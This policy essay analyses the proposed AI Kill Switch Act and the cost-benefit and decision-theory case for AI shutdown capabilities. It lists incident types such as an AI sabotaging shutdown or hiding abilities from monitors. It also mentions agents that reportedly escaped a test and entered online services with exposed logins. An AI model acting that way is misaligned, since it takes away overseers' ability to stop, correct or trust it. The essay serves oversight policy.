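Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. They argue mainly that no law currently requires developers to be able to intervene when a system becomes dangerous. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll suggests that the idea is popular, but it doesn't measure what people would pay for it or how much service they would give up. None of the supporters quoted in the announcement quantifies the bill's costs or benefits.

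The draft text, dated ten days earlier and published by a member of the US House of Representatives, covers companies that meet three conditions:

- They operate an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
- They offer it to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
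- They and their affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The first condition includes large companies that build products on someone else's model. Such a company can stop its own product but not the model, which keeps running for the developer's other customers. A company that only publishes open weights probably falls outside the second condition, and a switch would have little effect on its models anyway. The bill also exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

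The Department of Homeland Security, acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, would have to update the definitions behind these conditions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and then every year. It would consider the burden on small businesses, the system's capabilities, national security and how the developer releases the weights.

The revenue condition matters because some standing costs don't shrink with the company. Suppose a smaller service has a tenth of the base case's L and K. If its standing cost is also a tenth, at $10 million a year, its break-even frequency stays at one event in 53 years. If it has to spend $50 million a year because it needs much the same engineers and on-call staff, the capability pays only if an event happens at least every 15 years or so.

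Every covered company would have to be able to stop its system from computing replies, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Suspending particular accounts or patterns of use is by far the cheapest of these measures. It is also easy to misuse against individuals, because the company would have to be able to suspend accounts that the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies as a risk, even if the only risk is that they will violate the terms of service.

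The requirements mainly affect the later steps of the response. A reliable switch raises w, and the power to order its use could raise a. But the bill contains no explicit duty to monitor systems for dangerous behavior, so it does little to improve detection, the weakest step in the base case. It doesn't explicitly require drills either, although the department could add both duties by rule. Companies would have to report an incident only after becoming aware of it, which gives those that want to avoid reporting some reason not to look for incidents.

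### Which incidents would allow an order

The government could order a company to act once the Secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
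- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The second item's two thresholds, ten deaths and $100 million in damage, are equivalent at the $10 million that US agencies use for a statistical life. However, the bill doesn't add deaths and damage. An incident that killed nine people and did $90 million in damage would cause a loss of $180 million but meet neither threshold, so the Secretary would have to rely on one of the other three items.

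Damage of $100 million is far below the $2.4 billion minimum that would justify a full halt in the base case, but it could justify a cheaper action. Suppose blocking a group of accounts costs a developer $2 million, and the developer does so by mistake once a year and spends $10 million a year to keep that ability ready. With the other success rates unchanged, this narrow control would break even if a $100 million event occurred every 16 months. Whether the bill is worthwhile for incidents near its threshold therefore depends on which of the available actions officials choose.

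The bill's supporters describe a graduated response as a central part of it, but the department only has to consider requiring one when it writes its rules. The options include slowing or restricting the system and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Officials also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. An emergency order, by contrast, must be proportionate to the incident. In the earlier example of a graduated response, staff caught every false alarm while the system was only slowed. This would lower the base case's break-even frequency from one event in 53 years to one in 73, so making graduated controls mandatory could be worth more than making the halt more reliable.

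The bill may not cover the incidents that inspired it. All four kinds of covered incident exclude anything that happens during red-teaming or other structured testing, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Lawyers could argue that the exclusion no longer applies once the agents escape, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece published by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, stresses that the agents roamed the internet for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services. That is a strong argument for stopping such agents quickly, but the bill should state plainly that it covers them.

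The announcement's other example is the suspension of Fable 5, which was a preventive order. Under the bill, the Secretary would have had to find that a covered incident had already occurred. The broad fourth category might have applied, but that would have required explaining how a model that complied with a clever request was pursuing an unintended goal.

### Orders, appeals and penalties

A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify affected users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review, and report to Congress. Keeping the weights makes a halt reversible, which limits the harm from a mistaken order as long as the company can appeal quickly.

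The bill gives the company 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and a petition left unanswered counts as refused. A company that petitioned immediately and lost would therefore have been shut down for up to five days, the length of the $1 billion halt in the base case. If it took the full 48 hours to petition, the halt could last seven days and cost about $1.4 billion at the same daily rate.

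The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. At $200 million a day, each extra week of a mistaken halt would cost users $1.4 billion. A deadline for the court might therefore be worth more than a shorter one for the Secretary, who would be reviewing their own order.

Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That is about a tenth of OpenAI's reported daily revenue of $190 million, but almost 15 times the daily revenue of a company that makes $500 million a year, the minimum to be covered. The maximum penalty would therefore be ruinous for the smallest covered companies and affordable for the largest, whose systems could probably do the most harm. A penalty set as a share of revenue would avoid this problem.

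The largest companies would still have reasons to obey. If the department believed a company was violating the law, it could refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to intervene. Defying a judge has more serious consequences than paying $20 million a day. A company that kept a dangerous system running against a government order would also find it hard to defend itself when victims sued.

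Other violations, such as failing to maintain a switch, carry a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $730 million a year. That is more than seven times the base case's standing cost, so even a one-in-seven chance of paying the maximum for a full year would make compliance cheaper. But a company that corrected a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it would not be in violation. This allowance is reasonable for small faults, but it protects a company that never tests its switch and learns only in an emergency that it doesn't work.

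### What a regulatory impact analysis would contain

Congress can pass the bill without estimating its benefits. If a committee approved it, the Congressional Budget Office would normally estimate its cost to the government and check whether it would impose large costs on companies. Homeland Security would compare benefits and costs more fully later, when it wrote the rules. For rules with an effect of $100 million or more a year, Executive Order 12866, from 1993, requires a regulatory impact analysis, which is an agency's written account of a rule's expected benefits and costs and of the alternatives to it. The base case's standing cost for a single company would reach that threshold.

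The Biden administration replaced *Circular A-4* in 2023, but an executive order in January 2025 directed the budget office to restore the 2003 version. The same order requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they issue a new one. It exempts rules related to homeland security, and that exemption would probably cover rules requiring the capability to shut down or degrade AI systems.

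Under the restored guidance, the department would start by explaining why companies won't do enough on their own. It has two good arguments: developers bear only part of the harm their systems can do, and a firm that maintains a switch may lose business to one that doesn't. The department would then need a baseline, a description of what would happen without the rule. OpenAI is already developing automated shutdown procedures, and the government has already caused one shutdown by other means, so the department shouldn't credit the rule with all the benefits of a switch.

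The base case shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a developer already has a switch, and the rule raises a from 0.8 to 0.9 and w from 0.7 to 0.8 at an extra cost of $20 million a year. The rule would then break even if a $50 billion event occurred about once every 118 years, a much easier threshold to meet than once every 53 years. But the power to order halts may also lead to more mistaken halts. If it doubled the rate of false activations to one every ten years, the rule would break even only if an event occurred once every 34 years, and it would do more harm than good in the base case.

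The department would also have to compare alternatives. It could require only the cheaper controls, add mandatory drills and monitoring, or rely on the voluntary standards that the bill would have it publish within 180 days. Jackson quotes a broader list from a 2006 discussion of protecting infrastructure after the 2001 attacks. It includes research subsidies, tax benefits for security investments, secure information sharing between companies and government agencies, and publicly funded reinsurance. In their study of legal measures, Romanosky and colleagues suggest that policymakers focus on promising measures that don't need the federal government. They also suggest that well-designed disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers could come soon. Such measures might improve detection more than a shutdown rule would.

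To estimate the costs, the department would add up the standing costs for every covered company, the service lost in justified and mistaken halts, and the harm if someone hijacks or misuses the switch. It would list fines and refunds separately because they are transfers between parties. At the base case's values, the expected cost is $158 million a year per company, or about $1.1 billion a year for seven companies. That is above the $1 billion at which the 2003 guidance calls for a formal analysis of uncertainty, with probability distributions instead of single figures.

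To assess the benefits, the department would probably have to use break-even analysis, and it should apply it to the industry as a whole. With five companies that each had the base case's costs, the rule would pay for itself if one of them caused a $50 billion event about every 11 years, or a $500 billion event about every 111 years. Officials could then ask experts whether they expect events that often, which is a more natural question than what the yearly rate is for one service.

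The timing of costs and benefits can also change the result. Under the 2003 guidance, agencies should discount future amounts at both 3% and 7% a year. Suppose a company spent $500 million on new controls and gained $50 million a year for 15 years. Those gains are worth about $597 million today at 3%, which is more than the controls cost, but only about $455 million at 7%, which is less.

The bill's schedule would make it hard to do all this properly. The department would have 90 days to issue its rules, but the 1993 order generally recommends at least 60 days for public comment and gives the White House up to 90 days for its own review. The order makes allowances for legal deadlines, so the first rules could come out with only a thin analysis. The department could improve it in the yearly updates, particularly as companies began to report incidents.

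Those reports could give analysts the record of incidents they now lack. But the bill would exempt nonpublic information in them from freedom-of-information laws. The exemption would protect trade secrets and details that attackers could use, and may make companies more candid, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking the government's estimates of λ. Publishing yearly totals by type and size of loss would solve most of that problem without identifying anyone.

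None of this work is imminent, because the bill was still in committee in late November 2026. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu and Moran could reintroduce it in the next Congress, and could then also require drills and settle whether an escaped test counts.

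## Objections to deciding by expected loss

A good impact analysis will persuade only people who accept expected loss as a basis for decisions. Some economists, engineers and philosophers don't accept it, particularly when the losses are extreme and the evidence is poor.

### Unknown probabilities

Since Frank Knight's work in 1921, economists have distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. A roulette player faces risk, but an official who wants to know how often an AI service will cause a $50 billion disaster faces uncertainty. Multiplying the loss L by an invented frequency λ may make a guess look like a measurement. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern have the same complaint about climate models, and told The Intercept that for extreme events "we cannot pretend (i.e., act as if) we know the probabilities."

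Strict Bayesians answer that anyone who acts is implicitly relying on some probability, whether or not they write it down. But Millner (2013) points out in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* that people who reject that view can choose among several other decision rules.

Under minimax regret, an official works out how far each option falls short of the best one in each scenario, then picks the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. In robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed, analysts test options against many scenarios and look for one that does acceptably well in most of them, even if it is rarely the best.

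The next table shows the yearly net benefit of three options at three values of λ. The full halt is the base case. The degrade-only option costs $40 million a year to maintain and $200 million to use, and it averts half as much harm as the full halt. All numbers are illustrative.

| Option | One event in 500 years | One in 50 years | One in 10 years | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
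| No capability | $0 | $0 | $0 | $650m |
| Degrade only | −$42m | $32m | $362m | $288m |
| Full halt | −$134m | $10m | $650m | $134m |

Suppose an official gives the three rates probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. The best choice by expected value is no capability, because the degrade-only option would lose an average of $10 million a year and the full halt $73 million. The best choice by minimax regret is the full halt. An official who wants a robust result might insist on losing no more than $50 million a year if events are rare and gaining at least $300 million if they are frequent. The degrade-only option is the one choice that meets both conditions.

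Rules that don't use probabilities still depend on a judgment about which scenarios are plausible, and that judgment is a rough estimate of probability. If the official leaves out the column for one event in 10 years, the largest regret is $32 million for no capability, $42 million for degrading and $134 million for a halt, so minimax regret then favors having no capability.

Comparing expected losses also takes less precision than the objection implies, because only the average λ matters. Having no capability is best if that average is below one event in about 82 years, degrading is best if it is between that and one in about 39 years, and a full halt is best if it is higher. An official who can't tell which range the average falls in has a reason to prefer degrading, because it isn't the worst option in any column.

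### When the worst case swamps everything else

An analyst who does assign probabilities may find that the answer depends almost entirely on the worst outcome, as it did in the earlier example with a truncated Pareto distribution. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this problem is hard to avoid. His "dismal theorem" works roughly as follows:

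1. An economist wants to predict how much people will be able to consume in the future, but doesn't know how widely the possible outcomes are spread. The spread has to be estimated from a limited number of observations.
2. No limited set of observations can rule out a very wide spread. Once the economist allows for this, the probability of a disaster falls only as a power of its size, which is much slower than on a bell curve.
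3. The less people have, the more an extra dollar is worth to them. That worth grows exponentially with the size of the disaster.
4. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power, so the expected worth of an extra dollar in the future is infinite.

For example, suppose a disaster's probability falls with the fourth power of its size, and each additional unit of size doubles the worth of a dollar. Going from size 1 to size 2 makes the disaster 16 times less likely and only doubles the worth of a dollar, so the larger disaster matters less. Going from size 20 to size 40 also makes it 16 times less likely, but makes a dollar worth about a million times more, so the larger disaster matters more. Further observations raise the power, which increases the size beyond which larger disasters matter more, but such a size always exists.

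Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost anything for a guaranteed bit of extra consumption in the future. Weitzman kept the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and tying it to the value of a statistical life. The minimum is about 1% of current consumption if a life is worth 100 times a person's consumption, and 0.1% if it is worth 1,000 times as much. The answer can still depend heavily on the value of a life, which nobody knows well in this case because the life at stake is that of a whole civilization.

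Some critics accept the theorem but deny that it justifies unlimited spending. They argue that it describes the value of the first dollar people set aside for the future, and that later dollars are worth less, just as someone who would pay any price for a first glass of water wouldn't pay it for the hundredth. People should therefore set aside some of their wealth but not all of it. Millner finds this unconvincing because it assumes that people can transfer wealth to the future with certainty. The critics' argument is weak for a shutdown capability for the same reason, since the capability only changes the odds of a catastrophe.

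Others doubt that the probability of disaster falls so slowly. The theorem no longer holds under a different assumption about what an ignorant observer should believe. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of distribution matters, but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Physics may also limit how much the planet can warm by a given date, but no comparable physical law limits the damage AI could do by then.

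The reply that Millner finds robust is to set a limit on how bad any outcome can be rated. Few people would pay large sums to avoid a very unlikely disaster, so a formula that implies they would describes their preferences poorly. But Millner shows that if a few people are extremely averse to risk, society's total valuation can still be unlimited even when each person's is limited. Someone therefore has to decide how bad a catastrophe is for society as a whole, which is partly an ethical choice.

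Even with a limit, probabilities too small for anyone to tell from zero can justify the expense of almost any safeguard. If extinction costs $543.5 trillion and a halt works as well against it as against other events, the base case breaks even at about one extinction event every 610,000 years. If extinction costs $80 quadrillion, it breaks even at one every 90 million years.

The same arithmetic can also count against the capability. If extinction is valued as an $80 quadrillion loss, the base case's $10 million margin would disappear if each halt had a one-in-460-million chance of leading to extinction, perhaps by disabling a system that was helping to contain a pandemic. An analyst who counts the remote chance that a halt prevents extinction also has to count the remote chance that it causes extinction, and there is no evidence about either. It is more honest to report the net benefit without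 such outcomes first, then show separately how much they would change it.

### Setting a limit on risk

Reactor engineers often ask how safe a system has to be before they ask what that will cost. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI needs safety limits of this kind, and that democratic deliberation should set them, not AI companies. Their paper is mainly about military AI, but the argument also applies to a developer that calculates N for its own product and decides for itself what result is good enough.

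Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, distinguished two ways of valuing harm. One simply adds it up, so 365 people disabled for a day each is as bad as one person disabled for a year. The other considers how much any individual suffers, so the second case is worse. Starr associated deciding almost automatically by expected harm with autocratic societies, and thought democracies used a mixture of both ways of valuing harm. He also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and leave others to decide which ones are acceptable.

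For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk that people accept in everyday life. His design target was far lower, about a hundredth of the minimum risk from natural hazards. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies, by contrast, promise in their safety frameworks to prevent outcomes such as "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a number.

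Engineers can express such a requirement as a safety integrity level. A protective system may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed at level 1, the lowest, and up to 0.01% at level 4, the highest. The switch in the base case fails 30% of the time, so it would not reach even level 1.

Measured by expected loss, reaching level 1 is worth $48 million a year in the base case. Level 2 is worth another $22 million at most, and level 3 another $2 million. A developer deciding by expected loss would stop when the next level costs more than it is worth. Under a fixed limit, the developer would have to reach the required level or withdraw the service.

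Regulators can combine a limit with a cost test. Khlaaf and West themselves refer to the principle that engineers should reduce the remaining risk to "as low as reasonably practicable." Britain's Health and Safety Executive explains its version in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). An activity that gives a member of the public more than a one-in-10,000 chance of death each year is normally unacceptable, whatever its benefits. Below one in a million, regulators usually ask for nothing further. Between those levels, the operator must take every precaution whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

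This test favors safety more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis does. Suppose a cost is grossly disproportionate when it is more than three times the benefit. The test would then require the capability in the base case if a harmful event happened at least once every 165 years, rather than at least once every 53. But a halt can also cause deaths, and an analyst shouldn't value the lives a halt saves at three times the lives it takes.

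A limit can also lead to a very different decision. Suppose the harm in the base case consists entirely of deaths, 5,000 per event, and the service exposes 100 million people equally. Each person's risk of death is then one in a million a year, low enough that regulators would not act on it. But the British guidance also treats a single accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability is above one in 5,000 a year. The probability in the base case is 100 times that limit.

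The switch wouldn't fix this, because even a successful halt averts only 60% of the deaths, and 2,000 people would still die. A regulator who applied the limit would have to keep the service off the market until the developer made such events much rarer, however large the switch's net benefit.

This is the best argument for having a limit as well as a cost test. But officials need to estimate λ to know whether a service meets the limit. If the operating record were their only evidence, they would need about 15,000 system-years without an event to show that events are rarer than one in 5,000 a year.

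### Who gains, who loses and whose future counts

The base case's $10 million net benefit combines gains and losses to different groups. If all the harm would fall on outsiders, they gain $168 million a year, while the developer pays $100 million and users lose $58 million. Economists often defend such a policy by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but the users are worse off if nobody actually compensates them.

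A total in dollars also doesn't reflect how much a dollar matters to different people. If a dollar matters twice as much to the outsiders as to everyone else, the net benefit is $178 million. If it matters twice as much to the users, who might be patients at hospitals that can't afford a backup, the result is a net loss of $48 million. The guidance for US agencies calls for a separate description of who gains and who loses, which at least lets readers apply their own weights.

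People who haven't been born yet can't pay for anything, so a method based on willingness to pay tends to leave them out. Some philosophers, called longtermists, think losing all future generations would be by far the worst part of extinction. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments can't base their policy on this view, because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would reject those sacrifices. They also argue that governments don't need it, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports far more spending on preventing catastrophes.

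Their example is a package of US measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that costs less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The calculation has three steps:

- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
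- At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if future generations count for nothing. With less cautious assumptions, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

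The method of valuing lives works fairly well here because the package lowers each American's risk by only about one in 1,800. The package costs about $1,200 per person over the decade, which most people could afford.

The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They think this is a low bar, but the estimate is still a judgment rather than a measurement. If the analysis counts only people alive today, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.08 percentage points, so their cautious estimate has little room for error.

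A result for the whole package also doesn't show that each part is worthwhile. Most of the itemized cost is for preventing pandemics. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion, and the listed AI measures are research and policy work, not shutdown switches. The argument supports taking AI catastrophes seriously within ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but it provides no values for d, a, w or f.

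One proposal would let longtermism influence policy through what living people are willing to pay for their moral commitments. If every American were willing to pay $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild after a disaster. This is easier to defend to voters than a policy that overrides their preferences, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks future people's interests matter whether or not living people care about them.

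### Paying to keep an option

Expected-loss calculations can also leave out whether people can correct a mistake. When harm is irreversible and better evidence is on the way, keeping the ability to act can be worth paying for even if acting now would be wrong.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of a hidden flaw that would cause a base-case event. Halting it today would cost $1 billion and avert $420 million of harm on average (2% of $21 billion), a net loss of $580 million. But suppose monitoring will reveal any such flaw before harm begins. A developer with a switch can then wait and halt the model only if the flaw is found, which is worth $400 million on average (2% of the $21 billion in harm minus the $1 billion cost of halting). Paying $100 million to keep the switch for a year is therefore a good investment, even though using it today isn't justified.

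The switch is valuable only because the developer expects to learn of a flaw in time to use it. If monitoring would reveal only one flaw in four, the switch would break even, and if monitoring would reveal no flaw before it caused a disaster, the switch would be worth nothing.

The main equation already includes this benefit, because staff halt the system only after they detect an event. Adding a separate option value would count it twice. But the equation covers a single year, so it is little help in deciding when to start building. A developer that decides to wait can't install and test a switch once an emergency begins. Publishing a model's weights is even harder to reverse than a decision to wait.

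Irreversibility can also be a reason to wait. If a developer spends $500 million on specialized controls and learns a year later that serious events are extremely rare, it can't get the money back. The case for starting early is therefore strongest for controls that are cheap or have other uses.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, applies similar reasoning to AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help create the tools to "pace" the automation of AI research. In its report, IFP supports preparing to pace the research but explicitly does not argue that slowing it is justified now. Because the report covers the development of new models and not the shutdown of deployed ones, it offers an argument for keeping options open but no evidence about the value of a shutdown switch.

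IFP proposes that officials and companies agree in advance on thresholds for severe risk. Crossing one would trigger "pacing", an effort to move researchers and computing power from the most dangerous work to safety research or to wider use of existing AI. Its 23 recommendations include a budget of at least $84 million a year for the federal government's AI testing center. IFP also recommends research on ways to verify how companies and countries use their computing power, a field in which barely 50 people work worldwide. It warns that without such tools, pacing could turn into a pause. The suspension of Fable 5 for all users showed the same problem with a deployed system.

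IFP also wants preparations to cost little, or to have other clear benefits, if the danger turns out to be unlikely. By that standard, the degrade-only option is a better starting point than the full halt. If serious events happen only once in 500 years, it loses $42 million a year, compared with $134 million for the full halt. A developer could still add a full halt later if new evidence pointed to greater danger.
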